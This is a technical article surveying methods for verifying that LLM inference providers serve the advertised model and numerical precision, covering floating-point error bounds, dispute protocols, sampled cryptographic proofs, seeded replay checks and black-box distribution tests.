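In the usual model of floating-point arithmetic, every addition or multiplication returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where the size of δ is at most the unit roundoff u. In 32-bit floating point (FP32), u is 2^(−24), or about 0.000006%.

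In a dot product of n terms, the software rounds each product once, and the product then goes through at most n − 1 additions. It therefore picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Multiplied together, these are at most (1 + u)^n, which is no larger than 1/(1 − nu) as long as nu is below 1. The largest relative change to any term is therefore

1/(1 − nu) − 1 = nu/(1 − nu).

Adding up the changes to all the terms gives

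|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × Σ|aᵢwᵢ|,

where aᵢ and wᵢ are the activations and weights. For n = 4,096, nu is 2^12 × 2^(−24) = 2^(−12), and the factor is about 0.024%. The bound holds for any order of addition, so it covers the variation that comes from server load.

The 0.024% tolerance applies to the sum of the products' magnitudes, which can be far larger than the result. If the magnitudes add up to 1,000 but the positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving 2, the permitted error is 0.24, or 12% of the result. Song shows that a tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the result would reject honest runs in such cases.

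The worst case occurs only when every rounding error pushes in the same direction. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives a tighter bound by assuming that the errors are independent and average zero. This bound grows with the square root of the number of terms. For 4,096 terms, it is about 0.0015%, with at least 99.93% confidence.

Both figures assume FP32 running totals. With BF16 totals, u is 2^(−8) and nu is 16, so the formula gives no bound. A provider whose kernels sum in BF16 therefore needs a much looser tolerance, which makes quantization easier to hide.

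### Telling the formats apart

Storing a value in a shorter format adds more error than summing in FP32 does. The floating-point figures below come from Song's rounding rules. The integer figures follow from the scale rule, because rounding moves a value by at most half a step.

| Format | Largest error when storing one ordinary value |
|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.05% of that value |
| BF16 | 0.4% of that value |
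| FP8 (E4M3) | 6% of that value |
| INT8 | 0.4% of the largest value in the tensor |
| INT4 | 7% of the largest value in the tensor |

A tensor is an array of numbers, here one whose entries share a scale. BF16 and INT8 have the same percentage in the table, but it refers to different quantities. With a scale of 0.01, INT8 treats three weights as follows:

| Original | Stored in INT8 | INT8 error | Largest BF16 error |
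|---|---|---|---|
| 1.234 | 1.23 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.134 | 0.13 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.0134 | 0.01 | 25% | 0.4% |

The first weight looks like an ordinary BF16 value, but the third could not have come from BF16 rounding. INT8 is therefore much easier to detect in small entries than in large ones. INT4 is detectable even near the maximum, where its error can reach 7%.

A checker who sees only outputs has a harder job, because each output mixes large and small weights. Suppose a column of weights follows a bell curve and its largest entry is four standard deviations from zero. Converting the column to INT8 then changes a typical output by about 0.9% of its size, while BF16 storage may change it by up to 0.4%. By this estimate, roughly a quarter of individual INT8 outputs would still pass, because the INT8 error is sometimes small by chance and the BF16 limit is wider for unusually large outputs.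 The chance that 20 independent outputs all pass is around one in 600 billion, so the checker should test many outputs of the same matrix.

The overlap is much worse if the contract permits FP8 storage. INT8's error then fits within the 6% limit for every entry larger than about a sixteenth of the maximum. A tolerance can enforce a format only if it is more precise than the least precise one the contract allows at that step.

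### TAO: settling disputes over a single operation

Under TAO, the provider normally runs the model without producing a proof, publishes a hash of the input and result, and waits for a fixed period during which anyone with the weights can rerun the request and object. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for open models, but a regulator or auditor with access to a closed model could also use it.

The model's owner first uses Merkle trees to commit to the weights and the graph of operations. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes that lets someone prove that an item belongs to a committed collection without sending the rest. The owner also commits to error limits for each operation.

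To set these limits, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and compared every operation's results between each pair of GPUs. They recorded the distribution of differences, took the highest value at each point in the distribution across all pairs and inputs, and tripled it. Limits across the whole distribution matter because quantization tends to disturb many values at once. Suppose results from the correct model usually differ by 0.000001 and occasionally by 0.0001. An output in which every value is off by 0.00005 would pass a limit on the largest difference but fail the limit on the median.

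For language models, these measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. Yao and colleagues calculate the theoretical limits separately for each operation because limits carried through a deep network would become too wide to be useful.

If a challenger's rerun differs by more than the measured limits, the dispute proceeds as follows:

1. The provider divides the graph into consecutive parts and commits to the values that enter and leave each one.
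2. The challenger reruns the parts and picks the first whose output exceeds the limits. This accepts all the earlier parts, including the inputs to the disputed one.
3. They repeat this until a single operation remains.
4. If its output is outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. If it is inside, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output meets the measured limits.

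When each round split the disputed computation into two parts, a dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 46% and 100% of the work of one full run. The loser forfeits a deposit. For a reply of many tokens, the parties would first find the earliest disputed step and then search within it.

Yao and colleagues tested a provider that deliberately changes the model's intermediate values. They used an optimization method to look for changes that stayed within the limits at every operation but altered the final answer. The ranges below cover both targets that were initially close to being the model's answer and targets that were far from it.

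| Limits | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, even when loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

The worst-case bound never rejects correct arithmetic, but an attacker can change the computation substantially without exceeding it. TAO therefore needs the committee, which must have an honest majority. The tests of the measured limits used 1,250 attack targets per model, so they could have missed an attack success rate below about 0.2%. A separate test on 1,000 honest inputs raised no false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. New hardware or software could raise that rate, and Yao and colleagues say that each new configuration may need fresh calibration.

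These tests provide little evidence about quantization. Yao and colleagues expect undeclared quantization to fall far outside even the theoretical bounds, but their attack experiments didn't include a quantized model. Their expectation is plausible for FP32, which they used throughout, because the measured errors in Qwen3-8B were mostly between 0.000001 and 0.00001. But most providers serve models in BF16 or lower precision, and BF16's unit roundoff is 65,536 times larger than FP32's. A provider serving BF16 would need new limits, and the FP32 results don't show how well those limits would separate BF16 from INT8.

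### Who checks when nobody objects

A reply that nobody challenges becomes final, even if it is incorrect. Yao and colleagues allow for dishonest challengers, and deposits discourage false accusations. But an incorrect reply is caught only if at least one honest party with the weights and comparable hardware reruns it in time. Yao and colleagues assume this happens in their attack experiments, because only the provider cheats there.

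Volunteer challengers have little incentive to keep checking replies, because they pay for the computation and earn nothing when a reply turns out to be honest. TAO therefore adds random audits, funded by users' fees. If audits and volunteers together examine 5% of replies and miss 0.1% of the fraud they examine, each fraudulent reply has a 4.995% chance of being caught.

A large enough penalty can make this sufficient. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty has to exceed

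saving per reply / chance of detection.

To deter a provider from using a cheaper model to save one cent, the penalty would need to be more than about 20 cents. It wouldn't deter someone willing to lose the deposit to alter one important reply.

### FlashProve-Next: random blocks inside a proof

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, needs neither a challenger nor public weights. While the model runs, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of blocks of computation, such as matrix products and attention steps. The provider commits to this record, called the trace, after the reply is finished. The proof then checks randomly selected blocks against the committed weights and rounding contract.

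For each selected block, the proof computes a reference result from the inputs in the trace and checks whether the recorded output is close enough. The earlier dot product, with weights 0.50, −1.27 and 0.031 and activations 1.20, 0.35 and −2.54, has an exact value of 0.0768. Storing it in BF16 may change it by about 0.0003, which sets the limit. An honest server would record about 0.0767 and pass, but a server that had rounded the weights to INT8 would get 0.0793 and fail, with an error about eight times the limit.

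The output of one block and the input of the next are the same entry in the trace, so a provider can't correct a value between them unnoticed. Every reference computation starts from recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from block to block. Song also tried checking only the boundaries between layers, but a rigorous limit was then more than 10^87 times the layer's own contribution in Qwen3-0.6B, so the check would have accepted practically anything.

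The proof also checks a sample of the chosen tokens. It recalculates the logits and accepts a token only if the committed sampling rule could have produced it within the rounding limits. In a synthetic test with logit errors of up to 0.1, this check accepted an average of 2.6 of the 4,096 possible tokens at each step.

### How many blocks to check

Let σ be the share of the computation that is bad, weighted by the committed cost table. The chance that k random selections include at least one bad block is

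1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half the computation is bad, 10 selections catch it 99.9% of the time. The default is 315 selections, 105 from each of three pools: computation on the input, computation that generates the reply, and the choice of tokens.

It needs so many blocks because a hash of the provider's own commitment selects them. A dishonest provider can see which blocks the hash selects, change a random value in the commitment, and try again. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service. If half of one pool is bad, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−105), so the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2^(−41).

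Detection is guaranteed only when the incorrect share reaches the threshold, which is 50% by default. A provider can get just under half of the committed computation wrong in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, without guaranteed detection. Song acknowledges this but argues that ordinary cost-cutting affects far more than half, and that mixing two models token by token would require keeping both in memory.

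Below the threshold, the check can still catch a provider that makes only one attempt. If 10% of one pool is bad, 105 selections all miss the bad part about once in 64,000 attempts. A provider that retries offline would need about 64,000 attempts on average to pass, which is feasible for a computer.

The customer can prevent these retries by supplying the random seed after receiving the commitment. FlashProve-Next has a mode for this, with 51 selections per pool. If the customer accepts only one commitment per reply, a provider that does 10% of one pool's computation incorrectly fails 99.5% of the time.

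A customer could also ask for a lower threshold, at a higher cost:

| Threshold | Selections per proof | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

### Tests on honest servers

In tests on five models with up to 30 billion parameters, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million matrix blocks. Another 1.96 million rows from other operations, such as normalization, also passed. Some errors in an earlier test reached 99.4% of the limit, as expected, because BF16 rounding can produce errors almost as large as the limit.

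These results don't establish Song's target of at most one failure in about a million honest replies. None of the 1.85 million blocks failed, but the true failure rate could still be 1.6 per million. A default proof selects 210 pieces of computation, so at that rate about one honest reply in 3,000 could fail. To support the target, Song relies on a mathematical proof that honest runs always pass if every kernel meets its rounding contract.

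By default, PyTorch allowed a matrix library to keep some partial sums in BF16 when processing prompts. With this setting, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows from two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the contract's limit, by up to 31 times. Turning the setting off and computing the logits in FP32 lowered throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. So "unmodified" serving still requires the provider to choose its numerical settings carefully.

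### Flagging a quantized model

Song tested several kinds of cheating on Qwen3-0.6B, using six prompts and generating 48 tokens for each. He simulated FP8 by rounding values to that format and converting them back. The table gives the share of the computation that the checks flagged, counting either each block alone or each block together with the computation that depends on it.

| What the provider did | Flagged by raw block | Flagged under the lineage rule |
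|---|---|---|
| Quantized all matrix products to INT4 | 0.681 | 1.000 |
| Quantized all matrix products to FP8 | 0.681 | 1.000 |
| Used Qwen2.5-0.5B instead | 0.824 | 1.000 |
| Skipped every other layer | 0.227 | 0.973 |
| Skipped every other layer and recorded zeros | 0.00011 | 0.987 |
| Kept only the last 16 tokens of context | 0.078 | 1.000 |

The figure of 0.681 is the quantized products' share of the total computation. All the quantized products failed, and the FP8 errors were typically 55 to 438 times the limit. The other blocks passed because they processed their inputs correctly, even though those inputs came from quantized products.

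The lineage rule counts a piece of computation as bad if a check fails in that step or in any step up to three levels back that supplied its inputs. Song introduced the rule because of the attack in the fifth row. Any matrix times zero is zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros for its inputs and outputs, and pass nearly every check on that layer. This attack saved 38% of the computation, but the raw count flagged only about 0.01%.

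The preprint gives two figures for that trick under the lineage rule, 0.987 in its results table and 0.38 in the text. If 0.38 is correct, it is below the default threshold, and a provider could use the trick without being caught. Song's first complete prover traced lineage back only one level instead of three, so the last column doesn't describe what that prover enforced.

The quantization results are more convincing because even the raw count is above 50%. But the table omits INT8, whose errors are closer to ordinary BF16 rounding than those of FP8 or INT4. It also omits the more careful 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ, and a quantized attention cache. Song doesn't claim to prove that neighbouring formats can be told apart. A provider relying on this check would have to measure the forbidden formats for its own model.

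A check that tolerates rounding error cannot detect skipped computation that changes the result by less than rounding does. A model processing a long text gives most earlier tokens very little attention, so leaving them out may have an effect this small. Song tested an ideal cheater that knows in advance which tokens matter least. At 32,768 tokens, it could skip 52% to 55% of the computation undetected. Recording one more number per attention head and token in the trace reduces this to 33% to 37%. A real cheater would have to guess which tokens to drop and could probably skip less.

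### What is proved, measured and open

FlashProve-Next is a single-author preprint without peer review, but Song labels his claims by the kind of evidence behind them. The main ones stand as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A provider with too much bad computation fails | Proved on paper, given assumptions about the cryptography; software for machine-checked mathematics confirms parts of the argument, including the sample sizes |
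| Honest replies pass | Proved for most common operations if the kernels keep to the contract; tests support this condition in some configurations and contradict it in one |
| Quantizing the matrix products exceeds the threshold | Measured for INT4 and simulated FP8 on a very small model |
| The newer, faster prover reveals nothing secret | Open: part of the zero-knowledge argument is missing |
| The method covers chunked linear attention, which some newer models use | Open: no proven rounding limit yet |
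| The method is practical for large models | Open: the largest complete proof is for Qwen3-4B, with only six selections |

Proving is still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a full proof with 153 selections took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Recording the trace on Qwen3-4B reduced throughput by 1% to 13%, depending on the batch size and the length of the text.

Song objects to integer proofs mainly because an honest floating-point server sometimes can't produce one. His tolerance check avoids this problem because it tests the arithmetic the server performed.

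The objection doesn't apply to a provider that serves Sable's integer function. A Sable proof shows that the reply is the only output this function allows, while a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider holds a record of a floating-point computation that leads to the reply and is mostly within tolerance. Two different replies can both pass FlashProve-Next's check if rounding decides between nearly tied tokens. A customer who wants to know whether the provider ran the advertised BF16 model can learn more from FlashProve-Next, but one who needs a single correct answer that an auditor can reproduce needs Sable.

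### Following random paths through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster check that does not prove each step cryptographically. The server commits to all of a model's activations and reveals only a few of them. This takes milliseconds instead of the minutes a full proof requires, but the revealed values leak information about the model.

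The verifier starts at a random value in the output and asks for all the activations that feed into it. With the committed weights, it checks that

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i),

where a_j is the output value, the a_i are its inputs, and φ is the activation function. It then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt. Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing unconnected random values, but they found that two models' activations often differ clearly only in the late layers. A random test in an early layer would usually miss the substitution.

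The formula requires exact equality, which works for integers. With floating-point activations, an honest server could fail the check if the verifier adds the same terms in a different order. The parties would have to fix the order of every sum or replace the equality with a tolerance such as the dot-product bound. SLP, another sampled proof from 2026, avoids the problem by converting the model to fixed-point numbers. However, this reintroduces the conversion gap because, according to Song, SLP's converted model chooses the same greedy token as the FP32 version only about 85% of the time.

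The security argument also needs statistical assumptions that neither a full proof nor Song's makes. Anchuri and colleagues require two conditions:

- **Trace separation.** If two models give sufficiently different outputs for a prompt, their activations also differ by at least a certain amount, except with probability ε₁.
- **A good test.** If the activations differ by that amount, the random checks miss it with probability at most ε₂.

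A substitute model then escapes detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂, or 3% if these are 1% and 2%. Both values depend on which models and prompts the tester samples, so estimates for one set of substitutes may not hold for another. In experiments with ResNet-18 image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the test never missed a substitute that behaved very differently.

These conditions cover a server that runs another model and reports its activations truthfully. A malicious server could instead invent activations or change a few outputs after an honest run. Anchuri and colleagues tried several such attacks without success, but they leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. The basic test can miss small changes. If a server changes only one of Qwen2.5-32B's 152,064 logits, a path that starts at a random logit has a 1 in 152,064 chance of finding the change.

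The trace separation theorem covers only substitutes whose outputs are sufficiently different. A good FP8 copy gives nearly the same outputs as the BF16 model, so the theorem does not cover it. The copy would probably fail an exact equality test, but an honest floating-point server might fail too. If the verifier allows a tolerance, whether it still catches the copy depends on the gap between honest rounding errors and FP8 errors.

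## Checks without a proof: replay, outside tests and hardware attestation

For checks without a cryptographic proof, too, the main difficulty is telling a good FP8 copy from an honest BF16 server. These checks take far less computation than proofs, and outsiders have already used several on commercial providers. The choice of check depends on whether the verifier has the model's weights, only access to the provider's endpoint, or a report signed by the provider's hardware.

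### Replay: comparing tokens under a shared seed

A verifier with the weights can use replay, which means running a request again on trusted equipment and comparing the results. As with Sable's proofs, one pass over the prompt and the finished reply is enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

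With greedy decoding, the verifier checks whether each token had the highest logit. Sampling makes this harder, since many different tokens are plausible at each position. Karvonen and colleagues solve the problem by fixing the randomness. vLLM and most other modern serving programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the highest total:

token = the i with the largest ℓ_i + T × g_i.

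Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its ordinary sampling probability. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same noise and predict the token.

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a logit of 5.0 and "green" a logit of 4.6, and the seed produces noise of 0.2 and 0.9. At T = 1 the totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the token should be "green". A rounding error of 0.01 wouldn't change that. A 4-bit copy with logits of 5.3 and 4.5 would have totals of 5.5 and 5.4 and output "blue". Without the seed, the verifier would have no reason to reject "blue", because the reference model gives the two tokens relative probabilities of about 60% and 40%.

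The method, Token-DiFR, scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest total in the verifier's run. Here "blue" scores 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3, and a token that matches the verifier's pick scores 0. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores of many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using replies of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts. The advertised configuration was BF16. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a batch of tokens from the wrong configuration scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models, and uses a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches.

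| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 attention cache |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detecting the FP8 cache takes about ten times as many tokens because the cache rarely changes which token is generated. With deviations this small, more than 95% of tokens often match the reference exactly, and a matching token adds no evidence. FP8 weights caused deviations of about the same size, and Karvonen and colleagues report that a few thousand tokens are enough to detect 8-bit versions.

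These numbers describe batches of tokens drawn at random from many replies. A single 300-token reply probably provides less evidence, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. A check of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens covers 25 to 50 replies of 200 tokens each. It can show that a provider was running the wrong configuration during that period, but not which replies were affected.

### How much honest variation to allow

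Replay depends on knowing how much honest runs differ. For the two 8B models, changing the GPU, the number of GPUs or the serving software made almost no difference to detection. These changes mattered much more for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the verifier accepted runs on both A100 and H200 GPUs as honest, it could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 from the average score. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the difference.

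The choice of software had an even larger effect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1% of tokens scored above 1.35 when the weights were 4-bit and above 0.52 when the cache was FP8. In an honest BF16 run in Hugging Face Transformers, 1% of tokens scored above 2.26. Karvonen and colleagues left this run out of their main set of honest configurations because they considered the difference too large to treat as noise. Including it would have caused a verifier to miss some quantized copies, but without it a verifier would flag providers that use Transformers to serve the advertised weights at the advertised precision.

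Detection also depends on the choice of summary statistic. In another test, the sampler ignored the logits 1% of the time and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. The average score did not reveal this fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier looking for both quantization and rare sampling faults should therefore calculate several statistics.

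A simpler check ignores the seed and measures how probable the text is on average under the reference model, but it is easier to cheat. A quantized copy tends to produce less probable tokens, and its provider can offset this by lowering the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues did this for the 8B models by running the 4-bit copy at a temperature of 0.89 instead of 1.0. The simpler check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

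Customers can already use the greedy version on open models without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of BF16 and an FP8 cache, which is consistent with Groq describing its service as close to BF16. SiliconFlow advertised FP8 and scored like FP8. The other three differed more from the reference. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

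A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the correct model only for greedy requests. To check ordinary sampled replies, the customer has to be able to set the seed, and the verifier has to know the provider's exact sampling procedure. With speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one, the provider would also have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token. Karvonen and colleagues outline such a check but haven't tested it.

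### Replay: comparing activations

Small changes to the model show up in its activations even when the chosen token stays the same. In TOPLOC, a method published by Ong and colleagues in 2025, the provider records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer. The provider encodes these compactly as a polynomial and sends it with the reply. The verifier replays the text and checks whether the same positions hold similar values.

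Ong and colleagues used one threshold for all models when comparing fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues report that this threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. When they calibrated a threshold for each model, the same fingerprints detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens.

Activation-DiFR compares random projections of the activations instead of the largest activations. The provider and the verifier multiply the final activations, usually 4,096 numbers or more, by the same random matrix to get a much shorter list, such as eight numbers. Such projections roughly preserve distances, so very different activations produce different short lists. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.99 at no more than 1% false alarms. Detecting an FP8 cache took 16 tokens.

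The provider has to send more data when its hardware differs from the verifier's. To detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200 GPUs, but 7.25 when the provider used an A100. TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes per token with matching GPUs and 32 with the A100. Even 32 bytes per token adds only 32 kB to a 1,000-token reply.

A provider can produce a valid fingerprint for text that another model wrote by running the advertised model over the finished text once and sending those activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the saving, since the provider still has to run the advertised model, but they also report that processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as generating one. If a 4-bit copy generates text at half the cost of BF16, the two steps together cost about 70% to 83% as much as honest generation,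 so some saving could remain. Combining the fingerprints with the token check prevents this, because the text must also contain the tokens that the seed requires.

SVIP, a 2024 protocol for open models, lets the customer check a reply without replaying the inference. The provider returns processed activations with each reply, and these are checked by a small network trained beforehand on the specified model's activations. The check takes little compute, but it can distinguish two precisions only if their activations differ in a way the network has learned to recognize.

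### Why secret weights rule out replay by outsiders

All forms of replay compare the reply with the model's logits or activations, which a customer can't calculate without the weights. The provider could supply the expected values, but it could generate them with the same quantized copy that wrote the reply, and they would match.

The provider of a closed model can still replay requests to find faults in its own servers. It can also let a trusted auditor replay them, with the same limits as Cankaya's emulator.

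### Outside tests: comparing samples of text

An outside test compares the endpoint's replies with samples from a version of the model that the tester trusts, such as a local copy of open weights or the developer's own service. It compares distributions of replies, so it needs many samples but no seed.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a two-sample test. They measure how often two replies have the same character or token in the same position. If x and x′ are reference replies, y and y′ are endpoint replies, and k counts the matches, the squared difference between the two sources is

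E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

The test statistic is zero on average when the two sources are the same. For one-word replies, suppose the reference answers "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20%, while the endpoint answers "A" 60% and "B" 40%. Two reference replies match 68% of the time, two endpoint replies match 52%, and one of each match 56%. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third gives 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. The tester then calculates how often random variation alone would produce a value this large.

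*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models differed from the reference weights. The result shows that deviations are common, but not how many of the 11 endpoints used quantized weights.

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one endpoint reply per prompt. The tester generates 100 more replies with a local copy of the model and orders all 101 by how highly the local model ranks their tokens. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to take any place in that order. Over many prompts, a cluster of high or low places indicates a different model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues report that the test can't reliably tell 8-bit copies from the original.

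Newer methods use prompts that expose a model's biases. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and their biases differ from model to model. Bruckner asked 165 models for a random number, colour, animal or city in four languages, usually 30 times per prompt. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while GPT-4o mostly returned 42, 37 or 57.

He compared models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. With all 40 combinations of task and language, and a threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations and about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6%.

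Bruckner argues that quantization should shift these distributions, but he did not compare precisions in a controlled test. In his results, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, the same model's answers at two providers by 0.23, and two different models' answers by 0.46. A quantized copy could easily differ from the original by no more than the same model ordinarily differs between providers.

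### How well text reveals quantization

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which also prompts an endpoint for random digits or bits. IRIS converts each answer into 179 measurements, such as symbol frequencies and run lengths, and trains a classifier on answers from known endpoints. A small pilot then determines how many queries the real audit needs.

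Zhang and colleagues also tried using a much simpler text classifier to distinguish other precisions from 16-bit floating point (FP16). Its only input was short sequences of characters from ordinary replies that Gao's group had published.

| Version compared with FP16 | AUC, Llama-3-70B | AUC, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.37 | 0.53 |

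The classifier separated the quantized 70B versions almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 8B ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that quantization detectably changes the larger model's text. This is surprising because an 8-bit conversion usually changes a model's replies only slightly, so some other difference in how the samples were produced might have contributed. The score for 32-bit floating point was 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected for two versions that should be nearly identical, which suggests that the AUCs are fairly noisy. The safest conclusion is that success on one model doesn't predict success on another, even with the same classifier and number formats.

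A test that detects no difference is weak evidence that the provider served the model it promised. Before relying on such a result, the tester should make a quantized copy of the same model and check that the method can detect it.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that providers legitimately use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. A test calibrated on one reference setup may flag all of these differences, so Mei and colleagues calibrate theirs on 16 to 19 configurations that they regard as legitimate.

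Their method measures how surprising each reply is to a local copy of the advertised model. For token t, let s_t be the negative log of its probability, H_t the average value to expect at that position, and σ_t² the variance. The score of a reply is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

If a reply's total surprise is 12 above expectation and its variance is 9, then z = 12/√9 = 4. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average zero, which removes differences that affect every reply similarly. The auditor then counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest configurations would produce, for example more than 7 out of 200.

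API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. But the configurations it counts as honest include FP8 weights and, in some cases, INT4 weights, so it can't catch a provider that promises BF16 and serves one of those accepted formats instead. Eight endpoints that served FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, almost always passed the test on short replies. The method is useful for detecting a different model, but a customer who cares about precision would have to remove the quantized versions from the honest set and recalibrate the test.

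### Why a difference doesn't identify its cause

An outside test can show that two endpoints behave differently, but many causes produce the same kind of difference. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers that offered the same open model through OpenRouter. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs. Some of the results for pairs with a stated precision were:

| Model | Stated precisions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
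| Llama 3.3 70B | BF16 and FP16 | 0.53 |
| | FP8 and BF16 | 0.68 |
| | FP8 and FP8 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | FP4 and FP8 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Nemo | FP8 and FP8 | 1.00 |

The first and fourth rows fit the idea that IRIS detects precision, but the other rows contradict it. Two Llama providers that both declared FP8 differed as much as one with FP8 and one with BF16, and two Mistral providers that declared the same format were perfectly distinguishable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to different kernels. One of the declared formats may also have been wrong, and the text doesn't give enough information to determine which explanation is correct.

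In a similar example, API-TAIL flagged one Gemma endpoint with FP4 weights in 13.5% of audits on long replies. It flagged another, which had no stated precision but ignored the requested temperature, in 13.4%. It flagged a Qwen endpoint with FP8 weights in 99%, probably because the provider had added its own system prompt.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent 12 fixed prompts, 50 times each, to seven services offering a DeepSeek model. They compared the answers with probabilities from the developer's service. The developer's service passed, but the other six all differed significantly. Of those six, the one labelled FP8 had the smallest average difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that text alone can't prove which component changed or whether the change was deliberate.

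A tester can narrow down the cause by changing one setting at a time in a local copy. If a BF16 copy with the provider's chat template still differs from the endpoint and an FP8 copy matches it, quantization becomes the most likely explanation. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar with their reference scores for BF16, FP8 and 4-bit versions. A match isn't conclusive, because a different kernel or template might produce similar results. The tester would have good reason to ask the provider for its configuration, but too little evidence to accuse it of fraud.

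### Partial routing

A provider can make a test weaker by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If the share is ε, the customer receives replies from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the advertised model's distribution of replies and R is the substitute's. Suppose full replacement raises a test's average score by d. Partial routing raises it by only εd. The random error in an average of m replies shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so m has to grow by a factor of 1/ε² to make the smaller change equally visible. If 20 queries reveal a full replacement, routing 10% of requests elsewhere raises the number to about 2,000.

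The task is easier if the substitute sometimes gives replies that the advertised model almost never would. If it does so in a share q of its replies, the number of queries needed for a miss rate of δ is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

With ε = 10%, q = 50% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 60, compared with 6 for full replacement. Zhang and colleagues found that, for clearly different commercial models, IRIS needed roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to detect shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. These figures are medians from a test of how well honest and mixed batches can be told apart. The stricter version that Zhang and colleagues recommend for real audits needs more queries.

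A quantized copy is more likely to require the larger number, since it seldom produces output that the original never would. IRIS already had trouble distinguishing closely related models. In a test with 80 queries and a 30% share, it was suitable for 218 of 272 model pairs and detected the substitution in those 85% of the time. The 54 unsuitable pairs included close relatives such as two Qwen3 models.

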